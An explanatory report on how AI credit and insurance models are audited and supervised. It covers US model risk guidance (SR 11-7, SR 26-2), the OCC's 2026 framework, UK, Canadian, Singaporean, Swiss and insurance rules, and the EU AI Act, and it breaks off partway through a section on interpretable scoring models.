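# Auditing AI decision systems in finance, insurance and other regulated industries: what is required and what is done

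## What an audit of an AI decision system is

Banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which claims to pay and whom to interview for a job. An AI decision system is such a model together with the data, software and people around it. In an audit, someone other than the builders assesses the system against stated expectations, so that its owner has to answer for what it does. Financial auditing is long established and has detailed professional standards. AI auditing is newer, and its auditors have few agreed procedures and mostly devise their own, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024).

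Much of the checking done in regulated industries is not called an audit. Banks test their models as part of model risk management, which covers how a firm lists, tests, approves and monitors its models. Government examiners then review how well each bank does this.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan. The lender uses a machine-learning model, fitted to the records of past borrowers, to estimate her chance of default from her income, debts, length of credit history and recent missed payments. The estimate is 9%. The lender refuses anyone above 6%, so it rejects her application, and no employee looks at it.

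At least five people might ask about that refusal, and they want to know different things.

The applicant wants to know why she was refused and what would have to change. In the United States, the lender must send her an adverse action notice, which states the main reasons or her right to ask for them. A counterfactual might be more useful to her. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gives the example that a mortgage would have been approved if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower.

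The lender's validator, who tests models that other people built, checks whether the 9% is right for borrowers like her as a group. That means checking whether about nine in a hundred of them default, and whether the figure still holds for loans made since the developers fitted the model. The internal auditor checks whether the validator did that work well, and whether anyone fixed the problems the validator found. The supervisor, a public authority, is concerned with whether bad models could cost the lender serious money and whether the lender is breaking the law in how it treats customers.

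An outside auditor usually has a narrower task, such as comparing approval rates between men and women or looking for a less discriminatory alternative (another model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups).

A good answer to one of these people can be useless to another. For example, the 9% figure may be accurate even though the notice gives the applicant the wrong reasons for it.

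### Who does the checking, and who hears the result

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, "with the implicit or explicit objective of accountability". Independence means that the assessors are not part of the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be a particular system or a close stand-in for one, so a model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not qualify. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as precise as a numerical threshold. The result must be intended to inform a judgement with consequences, which excludes much abstract academic work on fairness.

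Validation is the testing of a model's design, data and results by people who did not build it, usually employees of the same firm. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, divides validation into reviewing whether the design makes sense, comparing the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model once it is in use. Validators report inside the firm, typically to its risk managers. They are useful only if they have the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed, a combination the regulators call "effective challenge".

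Validation can count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition. Lam and colleagues would not count it as one, or at least not as an external one. They class the model evaluations that US banks carried out under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, as self-assessment because the evaluations lacked robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced SR 11-7, but the objection still applies because most validators are paid by the firm whose models they judge. Validation may therefore give outsiders little reason for confidence, even if it serves the lender well.

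Internal audit is the unit within a firm that checks whether controls such as validation are carried out and work. It reports directly to the governing body, normally the board. Under the *International standards* of the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, this reporting line is what protects its independence. Internal auditors do not normally repeat the validator's tests. In the loan case, they might read only the validation file and the list of unresolved problems, and never open the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that guidelines on model risk generally call for no more than this from internal audit, although some, including those of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, also call for an independent review of whether the models are sound. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible,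 partly because firms rarely share the results.

A supervisory examination is an inspection of a firm by a public authority with legal power over it. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. An old edition of the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, archived in 2004, describes examiners doing at least some of their work on the bank's premises, rating its condition, reaching a conclusion about its risks and writing a report of examination. Examiners answer to the agency's supervisory office and also communicate their findings to the bank's board and management, according to the OCC's *Examination Planning and Control* from the same period. Because the examination concerns the whole bank, one car-loan model is a small part of it, and the loan applicant will not see the report.

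A third-party audit comes from an outside body, which reports to whoever commissioned the work and sometimes to a regulator or the public. Who chooses and pays that body varies, and writers disagree about which arrangements count as third-party. Lam and colleagues, most of whom worked at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, allow the audited company to pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in the audit of company accounts. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, and classes paid outsiders, including the big accountancy firms, as second-party auditors. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract as an internal auditor. So if a lender pays an accountancy firm to test its loan model, the work could be a third-party, second-party or internal audit, depending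 on the definition.

The dispute over terminology reflects a real trade-off between independence and access. An auditor with no contract can choose its own targets and methods, but it struggles to get data and the company may retaliate against it. A hired auditor gets access but depends on the company for its fee.

### What there is to inspect

All of these people need evidence. Auditability is the degree to which a system's records, design and available access allow an assessment. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) puts this in practical terms, as whether an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, such as logs and design documents, that answer a concrete question. For the car loan, an auditor might ask which version of the model scored the application, what income figure it received, and who set the cutoff at 6%. If the lender kept only the outcome, nobody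 can answer these questions, however simple the model. A model that nobody can interpret may still be auditable if its logs, data and test records are in order, which is why Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability.

Authorities use two other words, "interpretability" and "explainability", in opposite senses. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model's inner workings turn inputs into outputs, and explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a particular output to a person. By these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable, because one can give reasons for an output without being able to trace the computation. Those reasons usually come from a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has run and which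 can be wrong. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor may well conclude that a model has them to a certain extent.

NIST, the US standards agency, reverses the two terms. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the output means to the user. US bank regulators have also defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is closer to NIST's sense. A demand for "explainability" could therefore mean that the lender should document the model's mechanics or that it should write a letter the applicant can follow, and the lender has to check which. I think the BIS usage suits lending better because it gives the validator's need and the applicant's need separate names.

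How much anyone can read also depends on the kind of model. A scorecard, the traditional tool of consumer lending, assigns points for each characteristic (more for ten years of credit history than for two) and adds them up, so anyone with the table can recompute an applicant's score by hand and see where she lost points. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, each a chain of if-then splits. A person can follow one small tree but not the whole collection; Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a suggestion that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. Because the ensemble is still a fixed calculation, an auditor with the model and the inputs can run the application again, get the same 9%, and change one input at a time to see what affects the result. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can produce different answers from the same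 file, because at the usual settings it picks each next word partly by chance. It also has billions of parameters, and its developer often discloses little about the training data. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative AI from the scope of their 2026 guidance.

### The steps of an audit

Researchers divide the audit process into different stages. Birhane and colleagues use four. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses seven, based on a survey of audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses five, including a separate stage for the judgement that follows the tests. Combined and applied to the car loan, the steps are roughly as follows.

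1. Choose the target. The auditor may look at the model alone, or also at the 6% cutoff, the supplier of the credit data and any staff who can overrule a refusal. If the cutoff is the problem, an audit of the model alone will miss it.
2. Fix the criteria. Nobody can test "the lender treats groups fairly" as it stands. One can test whether any group's approval rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate (the fraction is called the impact ratio). Lam and colleagues ask for criteria on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is actually obtainable. Some choices remain even so: does approval at a much higher interest rate count as approval?
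3. Gather evidence. This means documents, logs, past applications and interviews, plus some access to the model. With black-box access the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs; white-box access opens up internals such as code and parameters. The auditor also has to establish that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching the lender's staff repeat a calculation.
4. Test. The auditor either runs the tests or reviews tests that the lender ran. Running them is the better guard against rubber-stamping. Reviewing them is cheaper, and Lam and colleagues, who prefer it, add that auditors who do their own testing end up vouching for their own work.
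5. Judge. Someone decides whether the results meet the criteria. A risk assessment can end in a list of concerns, but an audit of compliance has to end in a pass or a fail.
6. Report. The report gives the result on each criterion, the overall opinion and what the auditor left out of scope. Its readers may be the board, a regulator or the public, though confidentiality agreements with clients often keep the public out.
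7. Remedy. The lender corrects the model, reconsiders people it wrongly refused, or faces a penalty.

Most of the available tools are for the tasks in the middle of this list. Of the 390 audit tools that Ojewale and colleagues collected, more than 180 deal with setting and managing standards and more than 110 with measuring performance. Fewer than 15 support advocacy after an audit has found harm, and two help communicate results. The collection stops in September 2023 and consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations, so the overall imbalance matters more than the exact counts.

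### Three things "the gap" can mean

People who complain of a gap between the audits that rules require and the audits that happen may mean that audits cover too little, that their criteria are badly worded, or that nobody acts when a system fails an audit. Fixing one of these problems does little for the others.

Sometimes there was no audit. No rule may apply to the lender, or the lender may decide that the rule doesn't cover its system. The wording of New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, leaves companies substantial discretion over whether the law covers their technology, according to an analysis by Wright and colleagues cited by Jin and colleagues.

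Some audits have complied with a rule without achieving its purpose. The clearest example comes from outside finance, in a study by Jin and colleagues of five public reports in which US forensic laboratories tested probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses DNA samples for criminal cases. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard, ASB 018, but fell short of its goals at every stage from scope to communication. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software in conditions where it had failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Jin and colleagues attribute much of this to undefined terms in the standard and to requirements to "address" or "consider" something, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing.

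Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done work that it did not report. But a rule that required the car lender to "consider" how its cutoff affects different groups would have the same weakness, because nothing in the mechanism is specific to DNA.

Even a sound audit can have no effect. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups, and concluded that only a subset of AI audits led to the intended accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives an example of one that did, in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for improper use of children's data. The office had the power to impose a fine, which journalists and university researchers do not. The same paper discusses Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing",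 where a powerful organisation uses an audit to appear accountable when it is not. An organisation can do this with an audit that tested very little or with a thorough one that everybody ignored.

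## What bank and insurance supervisors require

Bank and insurance supervisors mostly expect firms to check their own models, and public examiners may later review those checks. None of the texts below requires a firm to hire an outside auditor for a lending or pricing model. Most are guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law, and the US guidance became much looser in 2026.

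### SR 11-7, the American guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Banks had gone into the 2008 financial crisis with models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes SR 11-7 as the regulators' attempt to stop that from happening again. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

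The guidance covered method in detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, mentions passages on verifying computer code, early-warning metrics, and validators' reporting lines and pay. Another passage dealt with overrides, cases where staff depart from the model's result. At the car lender, a validator following that passage might have pulled the files of applicants whom staff approved despite an estimate above 6% and checked how they repaid.

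All this guidance was legally only advice, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Small banks seem to have read it that way too, because in 2025 the OCC had to tell them that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

### What a bank does under SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. A bank applying SR 26-2 to the car-loan system would first ask whether the system counts as a model.

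The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. The current one excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rules not based on such theory. The 9% estimate clearly comes from a model. The rule that refuses everyone above 6% is harder to classify. A bank could argue that the cutoff alone is just a deterministic rule, even though it determines who gets a loan. The bank would still have to consider the cutoff as part of how it uses the model, because the agencies warn that a sound model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it.

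Next the bank assesses the model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how heavily business decisions depend on the model's output, and can be measured by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and banks generally rank models higher if they serve regulatory requirements or help manage the bank's financial risks. The bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which is greater when the model is more complex, makes more assumptions or uses weaker data. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether its importance grows.

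This scale measures money. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to the bank's reputation. A small loan programme could wrongly refuse many people and still rank low if the bank lost little money. Fair-lending law protects those applicants, but a validator who follows only the model-risk guidance has no strong reason to look for them.

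Validation has the same three parts as before.

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators assess the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. Where they cannot usefully examine a model's theory, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. For the car loan, validators might ask why the developers chose those years of past borrowers, and whether a plain scorecard ranks applicants in much the same order.
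- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare predictions with events. If borrowers with an estimate of 5% default at a rate of 8%, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The bank sets the threshold for concern. For the woman in the example there will be no outcome to compare, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Someone has to keep checking that the model still works as customers, products and markets change. The agencies set no interval.

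Banks normally validate a model before using it. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it takes extra care, for instance by limiting the model's uses.

The agencies have kept "effective challenge" as the standard for model validators but changed what it rests on. Orrick notes that the criteria used to be incentives, competence and influence, and are now expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. The agencies have also dropped most of the old material on separating validators from developers. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the organisation is structured. A separate department can indeed rubber-stamp a model, but an outsider can check a reporting line in a few minutes, while judging rigour requires reading the validation work itself.

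Internal audit still checks that validation works, but the agencies describe this role only for "cases where internal audit is part of" a bank's model risk management. They have dropped the 2011 list of specific audit tasks.

SR 26-2 also has very little legal force. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. It is relevant to a smaller bank only if the bank has significant exposure to model risk, for example because its models are unusually numerous and complex. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So if the car lender never validated its model, an examiner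 could not object simply because it had ignored the guidance, but would have to argue that the omission was unsafe or illegal.

The agencies withdrew older texts at the same time. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, lists among them the 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, the OCC's manual for examiners. Before the withdrawal, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noted that the booklet's 2021 edition updated the older guidance for AI and directed examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating their models. SR 26-2 contains no such instruction.

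### The agencies' reasons and the objections

The agencies said they rewrote the guidance because of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose and that fast-moving technologies might need a different approach. She wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risk, above all on the problems that make banks fail.

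The same reasoning lies behind the most disputed line in SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, including the tree ensemble in the car-loan example, stay within scope. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management and governance for the excluded systems. A lender that replaced its tree ensemble with a large language model would therefore move the decision out of the guidance, even though the new system is harder to check.

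The *American Banker* article accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The old guidance assumed a single model with a named owner and a named validator. When several agents work on one process, each uses another's output as its input, so an early error can pass through many steps before anyone notices it. The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The article gives this finding too much weight, because the Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include non-binding statements. The finding meant that Congress should have received the text for review, but it did not make the guidance enforceable.

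A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, denies that regulators have stepped back. It argues that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework, and that existing risk expectations and the other rules on what banks do with AI outputs still apply. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise says that examiners already have some tools they can use.

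Both camps think a bank must control its generative AI, but they differ over what happens when a bank does so badly. Under the old regime, an examiner could raise a missing validation before it led to any damage. Examiners can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, but that standard is harder to meet, and they may not be able to meet it until the damage is visible. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing rising AI-enabled risks, asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Critics fear that banks will cut back their validation, but there is no public evidence yet on whether they have done so since April 2026.

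### What regulators have issued on generative AI since

In April 2026 the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing of 9 July, still described the request as planned. Examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

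State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). That month a group of attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). The federal agencies also sought comment in September on new guidance about third-party suppliers.

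The fullest federal text so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners dated 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. According to a footnote, it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 deals with the rest.

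Its main idea is that controls should grow with the possible consequences of a failure, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a basic rule-following agent authorised to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that logic, an agent that refused car loans by itself would need closer supervision than one that summarised applications for a loan officer.

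The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence sets out sixteen components, including testing, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability, reversibility, autonomy and the effect on customers among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use. The framework also separates two kinds of human control, one where a person approves each output before the bank acts on it and one where a person watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

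Nearly every line of the OCC's framework is optional for banks. They "may" document a system's purpose, and validation principles "may be instructive". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But examiners will have it with them when they visit, and after fifteen years in which supervisory advice worked much like law, many banks will probably prepare for questions based on it anyway.

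### Explainability, mostly by implication

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six model risk documents from five countries (Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States) and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. They had to infer it in the rest. Without some explanation of how a model works, a board cannot challenge it, developers cannot document its logic, and validators cannot conclude that its design is sound.

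A strict reading of such provisions might rule out deep neural networks, because no one can firmly attribute their outputs to particular inputs, while a loose reading would require little. The bank decides first how strictly to read them, and the examiner decides afterwards, so explainability is a poor criterion for an audit under the current guidelines. The review also found that a model nobody can explain tends to get a high-risk rating, which brings stricter requirements that assume someone can explain the model.

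The guidelines Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed concern what the board, the validators and the model's users understand. They do not explicitly address a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models, and most of their requirements do not distinguish between audiences. Other laws cover giving reasons to customers who are refused.

Supervisors have firmer expectations for models that calculate regulatory capital, the cushion a bank must hold against losses. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, warned that a bank's ratings inspire no confidence if they come from a "black box" that the bank's own staff do not understand. The results of capital models must be "plausible and intuitive", according to Dutch supervisors cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. An AI model might fail that test by producing a counterintuitive estimate, even if the estimate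 later proves more accurate than the traditional one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting banks trade some explainability for performance if there are adequate safeguards. For capital models, those might include limiting complex AI to certain types of risk or setting a minimum for the capital figure it produces.

The review dates from September 2025. Neither of the American documents it covered is still in effect, and Canada has since replaced the draft it examined.

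### The United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which are mostly large. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because inputs and outputs can be qualitative as well as numerical, so it could cover a language model that reads an application and writes an assessment. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk.

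SS1/23 is one of the few texts to mention explainability. The PRA considers a model more complex if it is hard to explain, which can put it in a higher risk tier and lead to heavier validation. The PRA also expects banks to explain a model's merits and limitations to its users. Although the statement is not law, PRA supervisors hold banks to it, and this is now the largest difference from the American position.

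Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of any size, though OSFI expects a firm's effort to match its size and risk. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, whereas the American agencies excluded the newest kinds. In its 2023 draft, OSFI expected validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model, which was a more direct demand than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found in the other guidelines.

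The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its FEAT principles, on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, in 2018. Under these principles, firms should tell customers on request which data affected an AI-driven decision and how, and give them a way to appeal. In a 2024 paper on banks' practices, MAS observed that no established methods existed for explaining the outputs of generative AI, and that in some uses it was hard to find a correct answer to test them against. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents, which the American agencies left out five months later. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses, rate each one by impact, complexity and reliance, and apply controls to match. Firms would have twelve months to prepare once MAS issued the final text.

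FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, issued Guidance 08/2024 in December 2024. It describes FINMA's supervisory observations and what it regards as good practice on matters such as inventories, testing, explainability and independent review. FINMA is concerned that staff cannot criticise a result they cannot understand or reproduce. It examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, the supervisor or the audit firm, and it wanted to know what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

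The mention of an audit firm reflects FINMA's unusual reliance on private audit firms for part of its ordinary supervision of banks. The guidance doesn't require these firms to test particular AI models, but because they already examine banks, Switzerland would need to change less than most countries to introduce such tests.

### Insurance supervisors

Insurance texts are more direct about explanations, perhaps because supervisors wrote most of them with AI in mind. In 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for the sector, published an application paper that shows how its existing standards apply to AI and adds no new ones. Its starting point, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, is that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where a system materially affects consumers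 or solvency.

The paper gives insurers several ways to make AI decisions explainable. An insurer could use only simple models to make decisions, and use complex ones to challenge and refine them. It could also use a complex model with a post hoc explanation tool, while recognising the tool's limits. If the risk is high or the tool too weak, the insurer should consider a simpler model. If a system remains opaque, the IAIS recommends that the insurer adopt and document compensating controls, such as better data management and human oversight. The insurer should give auditors and supervisors more technical detail than it gives policyholders.

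This sequence is more useful to an auditor than a requirement for explainability alone, because each step gives the auditor something to check. For example, an auditor could ask a health insurer which simpler model it considered and why it rejected that model. The last step is the weak point, because an insurer that prefers its opaque model can skip straight to oversight and guardrails.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) took a similar approach in its August 2025 opinion to national supervisors, which is based on existing insurance law. The opinion covers AI uses that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including motor and home insurance pricing and much of claims handling. EIOPA expects insurers to match their governance to the risk, keep records, and give explanations suited to the recipient. As in the IAIS paper, other safeguards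 may make up for limited explainability.

US states regulate insurance. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by late 2025 about half the states had issued it in some form. The bulletin interprets existing law on unfair trade practices, claims and rates. It calls for insurers to maintain a written AI programme under senior managers who answer to the board, with an inventory of predictive models and an assessment of matters such as interpretability, reproducibility, drift and auditability. It also lists the documents state examiners may request, which gives insurers a reason to create them.

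Examiners lacked a common way to ask insurers about their AI, so the NAIC developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of four questionnaires. They cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data that go into them. Twelve states began piloting the tool in 2026. Because the insurer fills in the answers, the tool helps an examiner decide where to look but does not itself test the AI systems.

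Colorado has gone further, with binding rules. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on them, in ways that discriminate unfairly. External data means information from outside the traditional insurance file, such as credit scores or shopping habits. Regulation 10-1-1 sets the governance duties. It first covered life insurers, in November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. An insurer must have written principles, board oversight, a governance group drawn from different departments, an inventory with version control, and a complaints procedure that gives consumers enough information to act on an adverse decision. It must also review the framework regularly and report to the state's Division of Insurance. Colorado handles statistical testing for discrimination separately. The governance regulation leaves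 the checking to the insurer and the Division, with no outside auditor.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these instruments that imposes binding duties for both credit scoring and insurance pricing. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, so a credit-scoring model is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

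Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both.

The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), control the quality of the data and examine them for bias (Article 10), and write technical documentation before the system goes into service (Article 11). The system must be able to log events automatically (Article 12). Article 13 comes closest to a duty of explainability, since it requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

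Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works (Article 26). Lenders and insurers with systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the result (Article 27). Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

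Before a credit or insurance system reaches a customer, its provider must establish that it complies with the Act, a step called conformity assessment. Article 43(2) prescribes the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside certifier (a "notified body"). The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and verifies that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47), which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system complies. The Act requires a notified body for some biometric systems but provides no such route for credit scores.

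The Annex VI assessment may not be an audit as Birhane and colleagues define it, because Annex VI does not require assessors from outside the team that built the system, though a bank with ordinary validation would have them. Any outside scrutiny comes later, from the market surveillance authority. For systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, this is normally the national financial supervisor (Article 74(6)). The supervisor can demand documentation and, under stricter conditions, source code. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99).

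None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The delay may also reduce the number of systems the Act covers, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Lenders often refit their scoring models, and it is not settled whether a routine refit on newer data would count as a significant design change.

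### The instruments compared

"Expectation" in the table means a standard that is not law but that supervisors use when they assess a firm.

| Instrument | Binding? | What must be explainable | Who checks | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No | Nothing by name; interpretability measures are one option in validation | Bank's validators and internal audit; federal examiners | No |
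| OCC framework, November 2026 | No; a resource for examiners | Nothing; explainability is one factor in classifying a use | OCC examiners | No |
| PRA SS1/23 (UK) | Expectation | Merits and limits of the model, to its users; poor explainability adds to its complexity | Independent validators and internal audit; PRA | No |
| OSFI E-23 (Canada), from 1 May 2027 | Expectation | The model, to relevant stakeholders (2023 draft) | Independent reviewers in the firm; OSFI | No |
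| MAS FEAT principles (Singapore) | No | Data behind a decision and their effect, to customers on request | The firm; MAS | No |
| FINMA Guidance 08/2024 (Switzerland) | No | Results the firm has to justify to others | Independent reviewers in the firm; FINMA | No, though audit firms assist general supervision |
| IAIS application paper | No | Outcomes, above all those that affect consumers or solvency | National supervisors | No |
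| EIOPA opinion | No; it interprets binding law | Outcomes, in terms that suit the recipient | The insurer; national supervisors | No |
| NAIC model bulletin | No; it interprets binding state law | Interpretability is one item to assess | The insurer; state examiners | No |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Yes | Adverse decisions, in enough detail for the consumer to act | The insurer; Division of Insurance | No |
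| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Output, to deployers (Article 13); certain decisions, to those affected (Article 86) | The provider; then usually the financial supervisor | No |

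## How explanation methods work and when they mislead

A lender that has to explain a decision can use a model that people can read, or it can add a post hoc explanation to one they can't. Reading the model shows the actual calculation, whereas a post hoc explanation only approximates it.

### Models that people can read

A scorecard usually starts as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. If $p$ is the applicant's probability of default, then

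$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_dx_d$$

where each $x$ is an input, such as income, and each $b$ is its weight. Developers commonly sort each characteristic into bands first and replace each band with a number, its weight of evidence, which reflects the balance of good and bad past borrowers in that band. Rescaling and rounding then give the points on the card. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry's default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

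An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

The curve for debt might be flat up to $5,000, climb steeply between $5,000 and $20,000, and then level off. An auditor can print every curve and look for shapes that make no sense, such as a dip in risk for people with exactly three missed payments. Each applicant's score is still a sum, so the list of terms explains it exactly. In a small decision tree, the explanation is the path the application took, for example "more than two missed payments, and less than a year at the current address".

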